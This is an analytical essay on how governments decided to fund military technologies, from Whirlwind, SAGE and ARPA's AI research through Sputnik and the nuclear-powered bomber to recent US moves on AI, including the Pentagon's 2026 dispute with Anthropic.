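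Whirlwind became the model for the computers in SAGE, a network that gathered reports from radars on land, at sea and in the air and helped operators direct air defenses. The Air Force opened the first of 23 centers in 1958 and the last in 1963. The National Research Council puts the cost at $8 billion to $12 billion. Spread over the ten years to 1963, that is about 0.16% to 0.24% of American GDP, a large commitment by the 0.1% standard. SAGE worked technically but was outdated by the time it was complete. The main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, which it could not stop.

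Supporters of open-ended research can fairly say that SAGE helped the computer industry. IBM earned more than $500 million from it and used the experience to build the first large airline reservation system. The company that wrote SAGE's software trained thousands of programmers. But these benefits don't show that SAGE was a good defense, or that achieving them required spending $8 billion.

Mina Rees, who had supervised Whirlwind for the Navy, later said of its engineers, "They were lucky." She was right about the timing. If the Soviet test had come in 1953, when many Americans expected it, Whirlwind would probably have been used as an expensive scientific calculator until then. But Forrester deserves credit for building the kind of machine air defense needed before the Air Force knew it needed one.

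### Licklider's office

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, began funding computer research on a large scale in 1962. The Kennedy administration wanted better ways to command its forces, and ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, expected basic research on computers to help eventually. He put scientific merit ahead of immediate military usefulness. He hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work as partners, to run a new office for information processing.

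By 1965 the office was spending $15 million a year, far more than any other government agency spent on computing research. Much of the money went to a few universities for research on artificial intelligence (AI) and on better ways to share and connect computers. Licklider used hardly any formal tests. He chose people he thought were excellent, gave them several years of funding and judged their progress by talking to them. Later directors, several of them chosen by their predecessors, kept much the same vision through the decade.

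Computing research produced exceptional results, including interactive graphics and the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. AI programs of the 1960s could prove simple theorems and answer questions about toy blocks, but nobody could use them in a military headquarters. Since one budget paid for all this research, the success of networking made it easier to keep funding AI, regardless of AI's own results.

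### ALPAC and machine translation

American intelligence agencies wanted machine translation so they could read Soviet scientific papers. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating about 60 Russian sentences into English. The program used 250 words and six grammar rules. Its sponsors suggested that practical translation might be three to five years away.

Ten years later the government had spent about $20 million, and the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences whether to continue. The academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. The committee had readers rate human and machine translations of Russian scientific writing for clarity and accuracy, without telling them which was which. The machine translations did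 worse on both. The committee also considered the work of the Georgetown group, which in 1962 had needed people to correct its program's output. The corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than human translations.

ALPAC then found that the country had no shortage of translators. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, warned against trying to "meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". It concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. American funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for a decade.

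The committee had good support for its verdict because it had measured quality, cost and demand separately. Its main mistake was to underrate how useful bad translations could be. An analyst can use a clumsy translation to decide whether a Russian paper is worth translating properly. The Air Force kept using machine translation for this purpose and in 1970 adopted a program called Systran, which stayed in service for decades.

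ALPAC still wanted the government to support basic research on language and computers, and tools to help human translators. Agencies followed this advice much less closely than its advice on what not to fund.

### Mansfield, Lighthill and Heilmeier

In late 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, that barred the Defense Department from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Mansfield thought civilian agencies should pay for general science. The amendment did not specify a funding cut, and a year later Congress softened it to require only a potential relationship. But it made program managers more careful about what they supported and how they described it.

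Mansfield's rule made military spending easier to justify to taxpayers. It would also have made Whirlwind hard to defend in 1949, and Licklider's first grants hard to justify without overstating their military relevance. Mansfield's alternative depended on civilian agencies replacing the military money, but they replaced only part of it.

In Britain the sponsor was civilian from the start. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to the field, to assess AI. He relied on reading and conversations, and concluded in his 1973 report that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He saw value in automating specific industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but he had little faith in the work meant to connect the two, which was mostly on general-purpose robots.

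Lighthill's main technical argument was that methods that worked on small problems would fail on large ones because the number of possibilities grows too fast. Suppose a robot has 10 possible actions at each step. There are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible 5-step plans and 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need about three million years to try all the 20-step plans.

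John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, and Donald Michie, who led the work at Edinburgh, debated Lighthill on television that summer. They answered that AI researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion and that much of their work was on heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program ignore most of the possibilities. But the heuristics of 1973 were specific to each problem, so they didn't answer Lighthill's doubts about general-purpose machines. McCarthy also objected that intelligence was worth studying in its own right. Britain cut AI research back to a few universities.

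ARPA's support was becoming more conditional too. From 1971 it spent about $3 million a year on a five-year program in speech understanding. The goal, fixed in advance, was a system that could recognize sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of them. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the goal in 1976 with 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5%. ARPA still declined to fund the next stage. Harpy was slow and could follow only sentences that fit a restricted grammar, so it was not useful to the military.

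By then the agency's director was George Heilmeier, who wrote the eight questions for proposers. He found that AI researchers could rarely answer them, and he pushed the computing office toward problems such as reading Morse code through noise and interpreting sonar. His questions were good at exposing vague promises but less suited to research whose applications nobody could yet name, including much of Licklider's best work.

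### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

Military money for AI grew again in the 1980s, partly because of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, members of Congress and their staff treated a 1983 book about the Japanese challenge as essential reading.

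In October 1983, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* proposed an American program estimated to cost $600 million over its first five years. It supported the case for more flexible computers with an example from a recent war. Four aircraft had approached an automatic tracking radar together and then split up. The radar aimed at the average of their positions until it had lost all four. People could see the solution at once, but changing the software took several days.

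DARPA wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI together. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, preferred to develop the technology first and disliked promising particular applications. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, understood that Washington would pay for things it could picture, as Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains. Cooper got his way, and the plan offered one application to each service:

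- For the Army, a vehicle that would drive itself across country.
- For the Air Force, an electronic assistant to help a fighter pilot manage the aircraft and plan.
- For the Navy, software to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier.

DARPA chose these applications partly because they would "pull" the technology forward by demanding abilities that did not yet exist, and it planned to test progress through scheduled demonstrations. In 1985 the driverless vehicle followed about a kilometer of road in Colorado at walking pace. Within two years it was going about 20 kilometers an hour on an empty road, though shadows and changes in the light could still confuse it. A team that has to perform on a set date has reason to tune its software to one stretch of road. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) titles one part of its account of the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

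Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in November 1987, thought AI was not ready for another large push. He cut its funding sharply and favored computers with many processors working in parallel. DARPA ended the driverless vehicle project, and the pilot's assistant never entered service. The Navy got more from its share, because planners at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters tried out software that helped them reassign ships. By the early 1990s the rest of Strategic Computing had merged into a government-wide program on supercomputers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* puts Strategic Computing's total cost at a billion dollars over ten years.

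Turnover made the program harder to steer than Licklider's office had been. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting. Even the program's veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements, as Roland and Shiman found when DARPA hired them to write its history. A new head of the computing office decided to cancel their contract, reasoning that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

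Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing the reasoning machines that Congress had feared. That fear had helped secure funding for useful American research on chips and parallel computers, but it was a poor basis for judging whether AI was ready for the battlefield.

### DART and the desert races

One AI program from this period did help in a war. In late 1990, as the United States moved troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait, DARPA contractors quickly built the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which scheduled the transport and found conflicts in the plans. DART could handle up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at once, and let planners do in hours what had taken weeks.

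DARPA said that DART alone had more than repaid its thirty years of investment in AI. The agency was judging its own investment, and the claim depends on how much one values saving a few weeks. But DART had a strong test, since planners used it on a real operation with a deadline.

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles, this time offering a cash prize. In 2000 Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and it allowed the agency to offer such prizes. In March 2004 DARPA listed unmanned systems and "cognitive computing" among its eight main research areas. That month it also offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, within ten hours and without human help. Fifteen vehicles started. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after about 7.4 miles, or 5% of the route, and DARPA did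 not award the prize.

Eighteen months after the first race, DARPA held a second over 132 miles for $2 million. This time five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 miles an hour. After the first race, a sponsor would have had a good deal of evidence for canceling the program.

The prize worked as a go/no-go gate because DARPA paid no prize money to teams that failed. It also attracted teams that would never have applied for a defense contract. But most teams had to pay for their own vehicles, so the approach suits problems that universities and companies already want to solve. The course was also easier than a battlefield, because DARPA gave the teams a detailed list of map coordinates before the start and they faced no traffic or enemy.

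A third race in 2007 added traffic and intersections, and several of the leading engineers then joined Google's driverless car project. The military missed its 2015 target by a wide margin. DARPA used the prize format again in 2016 for a contest between computers that found and repaired security flaws in software. The following year the Pentagon began using modern AI to analyze drone video.

### How long the doubters were right

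A negative verdict on a technology can be right for the period a sponsor cares about and still prove wrong later. A distant benefit is worth less than an immediate one because the money spent on it could have earned a return in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar that arrives after *n* years is worth 1 ÷ 1.05ⁿ dollars today.

| Negative verdict | What the critics doubted | When it arrived | Value of a later dollar at the time of the verdict |
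| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts on ENIAC, 1943 | That thousands of tubes could compute reliably | 1946 | 86 cents |
| Panel on Whirlwind, 1949 | That the machine had a use worth its cost | 1958, with the first SAGE center | 64 cents |
| DARPA on the land vehicle, about 1988 | That cross-country driving was close | 2005 | 44 cents |
| ALPAC, 1966 | That good machine translation was in prospect | About 2016 | 9 cents |
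| Lighthill, 1973 | That general-purpose methods would succeed | The early 2020s | 9 cents |

The last two dates are partly a matter of judgment. Around 2016 the major online translation services switched to neural networks, programs that learn from examples through many simple connected units, and their translations improved markedly. A few years later, single systems built the same way could translate, write software and answer questions on almost any subject.

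The ENIAC critics made the clearest mistake, because the machine disproved their prediction almost as soon as it was finished. They had reasoned from how radio sets used tubes and had not allowed for a design that put less strain on them. The Whirlwind panel described the project correctly, but before recommending a deadline it could have asked the Air Force whether it needed real-time computing. Schwartz had good reason to stop the land vehicle, since the computers and sensors of 1988 were far too weak. The parallel computing he favored is also closer to what modern AI runs on, although AI chips descend mainly from chips for video games.

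ALPAC was right about the following decades and made few claims about what would come after them. More money in 1966 would mostly have bought larger sets of handwritten grammar rules, while later systems learned from huge collections of translated text that did not yet exist in digital form. Lighthill's report holds up less well. He was right about the methods he reviewed, but he expected the search for general methods to fade away, and his report helped cause that in Britain. Ten years later, the British government and industry, worried about Japan as the Americans were, launched a £350 million computing program that included AI, and they had to rebuild some of the expertise that Britain had let go.

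A sponsor could have accepted all these criticisms and still kept funding a few small groups. The Office of Naval Research had funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. When Lighthill reported, Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student working on neural networks at Edinburgh, one of the universities that kept some AI research. He later moved to the United States, then left for Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to take military money. In 2012 he and two of his students built the image-recognition program that led much of the field to adopt neural networks.

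## What triggers a large commitment?

Only three of the programs described so far passed the threshold for a large commitment, 0.1% of GDP a year. They were the Manhattan Project, the SAGE air defense network and the American response to Sputnik. Sputnik did not surprise the American government, although it shocked the public.

### What Washington knew before Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 180-pound satellite, into orbit. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces three years of warnings before the launch. In September 1954, Richard Bissell of the CIA wrote that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of launching one. In December 1955, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could do it by 1958, and in March 1957 they moved the date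 up to the end of that year.

Eisenhower's advisers also understood the propaganda value. In May 1955 he approved a policy paper that predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whoever launched a satellite first. That fall the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard, which still had two stages in development, over an Army plan that was based on the existing Redstone rocket and could have been ready a year earlier.

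Eisenhower had good reasons. He wanted the satellite to look scientific and not expose missile technology or slow the missile program. He also hoped that a harmless satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries in space, which American spy satellites would later need. But he misjudged the public. After the launch he told reporters that Sputnik "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota", and few people believed him. The Army then got its chance and launched the first American satellite in less than three months.

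Officials therefore learned little about satellites from Sputnik. The launch did confirm that Soviet rockets could probably reach American cities, but Eisenhower had worried about that for years, and his government had given its own intercontinental missile top priority in 1955.

### New agencies, then money

In November 1957 Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser. In February 1958 the Defense Department created ARPA to take charge of space projects that the services were fighting over. NASA opened that October and took over civilian space work. ARPA soon lost most of its space projects to NASA and the services, and turned to missile defense, nuclear test detection and later computers. Congress also began paying for more teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

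The largest funding increases came later. Kennedy (1962) asked Congress for $5.5 billion for space in fiscal 1963, up from $3.1 billion the year before and $1.8 billion in fiscal 1961. As a share of GDP, the request was about 0.9%, compared with about 0.3% in 1961. Between those two budgets, Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit Earth, and Kennedy decided to send astronauts to the Moon. Eisenhower had allowed a large space program while denying that there was a race, but Kennedy wanted to win one.

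### The missile gap

Sputnik also helped create a false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The Soviet Union probably had four missiles, while the United States had several dozen.

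The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and many readers took the estimate as a forecast of actual production. The first Soviet missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders bought very few and waited for a better one.

Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defense secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but Kennedy's defense budget message the next month included "a very substantial increase" in Polaris and Minuteman missiles. These were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than earlier missiles, which was a reason to build them even without a gap. Still, the program kept growing after the government had stopped believing one of the main arguments for it.

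### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the Air Force's predecessor began studying a bomber whose jet engines would get their heat from a nuclear reactor. Such a bomber could stay in the air for days and reach any target from American bases. According to *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), by Congress's auditor, GAO, the government had spent $1.04 billion on the idea by 1961 without flying an aircraft on nuclear power. Even in its most expensive years, the program cost only about 0.03% of GDP, too little to count as a large commitment.

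An early review of nuclear-powered flight was fairly accurate. In 1948 a panel organized by MIT found a strong probability that some version of it would work, given enough money and skilled people. The panel also warned that newer technology would probably make the aircraft obsolete, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) recounts. That December the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for the reactor, asked the Pentagon whether such an aircraft would be worth having. The Pentagon took more than two years to answer that it had a military requirement for one.

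In 1955 the Air Force specified a nuclear-powered bomber, to be ready by 1963, that would cruise at about nine-tenths of the speed of sound and dash to its target faster than sound. Engineers designing reactors to meet these requirements found that, with the materials available, the aircraft would be too heavy and its dash too short. In late 1956 an assistant secretary of defense put the probability of reaching the desired performance on time at "almost nil", and the government canceled the weapon but not the research.

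The expected date of the first flight kept getting later. In 1952 the Air Force expected it in 1956 or 1957, four or five years away. In 1955 General Electric, the main engine contractor, planned to start flight tests in late 1960, about five years away. In 1957 the Air Force expected a flight in late 1963 or 1964, more than six years away.

After Sputnik, a congressional subcommittee appealed to Eisenhower to push the aircraft forward, and the Air Force asked for an early flight. A panel of advisers opposed this. In February 1958 Eisenhower refused, because a demonstration flight would take effort away from the problems that a useful aircraft had to solve. But Garthoff (2016), a historian who had worked at the CIA, writes that the program's supporters in the Air Force, Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission blocked a move to cancel it that year.

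In December 1958, Aviation Week reported that the Soviets were already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. A Senate subcommittee chairman promptly said that Eisenhower could have all the money he wanted for an American one, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atom-Powered Bomber*. Eisenhower answered that there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the story. Aviation Week's later retrospective, *1958*, calls the report an elaborate hoax and says it helped extend American funding for a few more years.

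The Soviets did have a program, and an American test sped it up. From 1955 to 1957 the Air Force flew modified bombers 47 times with a small reactor on board to test radiation shielding. The reactor did not power the aircraft, but Soviet intelligence took one of the flights as a step toward a nuclear bomber. Americans, who knew almost nothing about the Soviet program, then cited it as a reason to continue their own. Garthoff found that changes in American estimates of the Soviet program followed doubts about the American program more closely than they followed evidence from the Soviet Union. In November 1961, after both countries had given up, two Soviet military leaders proposed spreading a story that their nuclear bomber had flown successfully.

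Kennedy ended the American program in March 1961. A first experimental flight would have cost at least another $1 billion, and he considered the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft still "very remote". By then, intercontinental missiles could do the bomber's job.

A congressional committee counted seven advisory groups that reviewed the program in about a decade. GAO found that such groups relied on short visits and briefings and that few members served on more than one. Several groups recommended working on the reactor and putting off the aircraft. This was sound engineering advice, but it kept the program going without settling whether anyone needed the aircraft.

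### Ten cases compared

The table applies the same questions to the nuclear aircraft and nine other cases. A "yes" in the second column means someone had made a credible calculation in the program's favor before the main spending decision. The percentages are shares of American GDP.

| Case | Favorable numerical estimate | Independent confirmation | Feared rival | Sudden shock | Patron with access to the top | Defined military job | Money committed |
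| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fission | Yes | Yes | Yes, Germany | Yes, Pearl Harbor | Yes, Bush | Yes | Nearly $2 billion (0.3% a year) |
| SAGE | Partly | Yes, in tests | Yes, Soviet bombers | Yes, the Soviet atomic bomb | Yes, Valley | Yes | $8–12 billion (0.16–0.24% a year) |
| Space and missiles after Sputnik | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, Killian | Yes, except for the Moon landing | $5.5 billion requested for space in fiscal 1963 (0.9%) |
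| Nuclear aircraft | No | Partly, on the ground | Yes | Yes, Sputnik | No, only Congress | Yes | $1.04 billion (0.03% at its peak) |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, Reagan himself | Yes | $30 billion (0.06% a year) |
| Strategic Computing | No | No | Yes, Japan | No | No | Yes, three | $1 billion (0.002% a year) |
| German fission | No | Yes, of fission | No | Yes, setbacks in Russia | No | No | About 10 million marks |
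| Psychic research | No | No | Yes | No | No, only Congress | Loosely | Over $20 million |
| Cold fusion | No, unfavorable | No | Partly | No | No | No | Small grants |
| Hafnium bomb | No, unfavorable | No | Yes, Russia | No | No | Yes | $30 million budgeted, then about half |

### A feared rival gets attention

Officials feared a rival, at least to some degree, in all three large commitments and in six of the seven smaller programs. Large commitments therefore made up 3 of the 9 programs in which officials feared a rival, only slightly more than their share of the whole table, which was 3 of 10.

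Fear of a rival is also a poor guide to whether the technology worked. The rival program was real for Soviet missiles, exaggerated for the German bomb and almost certainly imaginary for Russian hafnium. But fear of a rival probably explains why officials listened to some of these proposals at all. Few of them would have agreed to a briefing on remote viewing if the Soviets had shown no interest in it.

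Independent confirmation is more informative. None of the five programs without it became a large commitment, which suggests that screening usually works before the largest sums are at stake. The Strategic Defense Initiative is a partial exception, since it reached more than half the threshold without any demonstration that its beam weapons could do what the program required. Confirmation alone was not enough to trigger a large commitment. German physicists had as much evidence of fission as anyone, but Germany did not make a large commitment to building a bomb.

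### A number and a job

The three programs with both a defined job and at least a partial calculation in their favor all produced working technology. For the bomb, the calculation was of the critical mass. For long-range missiles, it was a finding in the early 1950s that hydrogen warheads would soon be light enough for a rocket to carry. SAGE is marked only "partly" in the table because its best evidence was a computer that already worked in real time, rather than a calculation. Radar, which is not in the table, also had a defined job and a favorable calculation.

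Projects with a clear military purpose but no favorable numbers to show they could work have a much worse record. Examples include the nuclear aircraft, the hafnium bomb and the Strategic Defense Initiative. A military requirement is easy to write, and it can stay in place despite evidence that nobody can meet it. When the National Security Council voted to eliminate the nuclear aircraft program in April 1953, a defense official told Congress that the 1951 requirement was "still valid".

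The need for a technology also has to last until it is ready. Intercontinental missiles took over the job of the nuclear-powered bomber and made SAGE's job less important. An official could have asked early on, about either project, what else might do the same job or make it unimportant within ten years. The MIT panel had raised this question about the bomber in 1948.

Requiring both a number and a job would also have ruled out some good research. Licklider's computing grants had neither. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026) recounts that in 1977 government auditors criticized the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Requiring both therefore makes more sense for a large program than for a small grant.

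### A shock and a patron

All three large commitments had both a sudden shock and a patron who could get a decision from the top leadership, and none of the other seven cases had both. The nuclear aircraft and the space program both had the shock of Sputnik, but the aircraft's supporters were in Congress and the Air Force, and the president opposed it. The Strategic Defense Initiative had the president as its patron but began in a year without a comparable shock.

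Shocks seem to matter because they change what politicians can approve. American leaders had known about fission for two years before Pearl Harbor and about Soviet satellite plans for three years before Sputnik, but in both cases the largest spending came after the shock. A patron then has to turn the alarm into support for a particular program. After the Soviet atomic test, the Air Force might have just bought more radars and interceptors if Valley had not known about Whirlwind.

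This result depends partly on how one measures size. After adjusting for inflation, the Strategic Defense Initiative cost about twice as much as the Manhattan Project, but it was a smaller burden because the American economy had grown so much. If the threshold were set in constant dollars, the initiative would count as a large commitment, which would suggest that a determined president can be enough without a shock.

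A shock and a patron don't guarantee that the money is well spent. They would have produced a large nuclear aircraft program if Eisenhower had agreed with the Air Force in 1958. A government is safest when it has a favorable calculation and a defined job for the technology before the shock, because afterward it will be in a hurry.

### Theories of military innovation

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argues that armed forces, like other large organizations, dislike disruptive change, and that civilian leaders force it on them when war seems likely, often with the help of dissident officers. The three large commitments broadly fit this argument, since Bush and Valley were civilian scientists and civilians created NASA. But civilian intervention can also stop a program. In the nuclear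 aircraft program, the Air Force and Navy wanted the new technology, and civilians at the Pentagon and the White House held it back.

Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) gives civilians a smaller role. Rosen argues that lasting change in peacetime comes from respected senior officers who create careers for younger officers in a new way of fighting, as the US Navy did with aviation. This can take a generation. The Manhattan Project and Apollo moved far faster, mostly through new organizations outside the normal military career path. Rosen's theory is more useful for explaining how a service reorganizes around a technology that works than for explaining the initial commitment. He also found that intelligence about enemies did little to guide American weapons research, which is consistent with the finding here that fear of a rival is a weak explanation for large commitments.

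Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) explains why a foreign rival was involved in many of these cases but was rarely the cause. In the United States, he argues, ideas for new weapons start with scientists and military officials well below the top, who build support and then use a foreign threat to win approval. In the Soviet Union's secretive, centralized system, leaders usually responded to a foreign development by mobilizing resources from above. The nuclear aircraft fits his account of both countries. American contractors and officers had wanted one since 1946, long before they could cite a Soviet one, while Soviet work became a priority after an American test flight. Sputnik fits less well, because its designer, Sergei Korolev, had to lobby Soviet leaders for a satellite.

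In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that whether a country adopts a demonstrated innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the country's armed forces must reorganize to use it. Cost helps explain why Britain, which had the first good calculation of an atomic bomb, left the factories to the United States. But Horowitz's theory applies only after screening, when everyone knows the technology is possible.

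Lin's article covers the earlier stage and explains why sponsors keep expecting too much. Program managers protect their budgets by playing down problems, people demand less evidence for conclusions they like, and the American military prizes a "can-do" attitude. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, called missile defense "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to any problems. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun before canceling it in 2021, partly because the heat of firing wore out the barrel.

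Most of Lin's cases are disappointments, but optimism was common in successful programs too. For example, the British committee that persuaded Bush to back the atomic bomb had badly underestimated the cost. Optimism therefore cannot explain which programs worked, but it is still a good reason for Lin's main remedies, independent reviews and go/no-go gates tied to measured technical progress.

### How far ten cases can go

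Ten cases are very few. If someone attached a "yes" at random to three of them, there would be 1 chance in 120 of picking out exactly the three large commitments. But the table has six possible triggers, which also make 15 pairs. If all 21 were random and independent, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is

1 − (119 ÷ 120)²¹ ≈ 16%.

The real risk of a coincidence is higher, because anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended. Valley is easy to call a patron with access to the top because SAGE went ahead, but if he had failed, he might look like just another physicist on an Air Force committee.

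The cases are also famous, and historians write much less about proposals that officials quickly rejected than about triumphs, scandals and strange ideas. Some of those rejected proposals probably had a good calculation, a defined job and a powerful backer. Nine of the ten cases are American, partly because the United States has published so much of its record. All three large commitments began within about sixteen years, when the country was fighting or preparing to fight a world war. Soviet archives might show a different pattern, particularly for programs that a leader could order without persuading a legislature or the public.

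## What have states done so far about advanced AI?

In nearly all the earlier cases, a government paid for the technology and decided who worked on it. Companies have provided most of the money for advanced AI and chosen most of the people who work on it, so governments have mostly reacted to systems that already exist. Since 2017 governments have bought AI, tested it, subsidized research and restricted who may use the results. In 2026 the American government also tried to make one developer change its terms.

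### Buying from companies

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to find vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, because the military was recording far more than its analysts could watch. Maven used neural networks for image recognition, which had worked well outside the military for several years. Analysts were trying the software in the field by the end of 2017. Unlike many of the failed programs, Maven had a defined job and good evidence that the method worked.

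Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract, after several thousand employees had protested. Other companies continued the work, and by 2025 a Maven contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company, had a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion.

The Pentagon wants to reorganize its drone forces. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command, a type of command that directs forces from all the services in one region or for one kind of operation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to name a commander by January 7, 2027, and start operations by October 1. Congress has to authorize the command, but according to the internal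 Pentagon memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

The memo also requires the services to set up career fields for robotics, which fits Rosen's view that lasting military change depends on new careers for younger officers. But the command's job is to build and use unmanned weapons cheaply and in large numbers, so it could spend a great deal without developing the general-purpose AI that the leading companies sell.

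In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements for that kind of AI with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's was for two years. If all four ran that long and the Pentagon paid the full amount, it would spend an average of $400 million a year.

### A threat to compel a supplier

A few months later the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut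 it off from defense work. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War, as Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) explains. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought the act's ambiguities could help either side and that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded. Ordering a company to sell an existing product on new terms is a smaller step than ordering it to train a different one.

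The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other treated it as essential. When the company refused, the government carried out the first threat. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing business with the company.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, according to Defense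 News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two of the three judges thought that the defense secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, and the third dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

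Hegseth reasonably argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations, and even the California judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever vendor it liked. But the Pentagon's approach was a poor way to get better AI, because it lost a system whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether it could have forced the company to provide the system.

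### A Manhattan Project on paper

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

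Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Roosevelt could approve the original Manhattan Project because Bush could tell him roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and what a factory might cost. The commission gave no budget and no way to measure progress. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, also pointed out that the commission's report had little evidence that China was running a crash program.

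In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense law, the US Congress created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee instead of the program. The committee has 13 named officials, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must study which technologies could lead to AGI, what rivals are doing about it, and how commanders could override AI systems. The section gives them no money to build anything. Their report is due on January 31, 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year. A House amendment of June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the Pentagon's AI office start an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study and prepare for AGI.

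The White House has also ordered a study. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries. The task force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities and the government's responsibilities, so its report is due on February 1, 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. It has only been asked for a report so far, but it is senior enough that it could give an AI program a patron with access to top leaders, as all three large commitments had.

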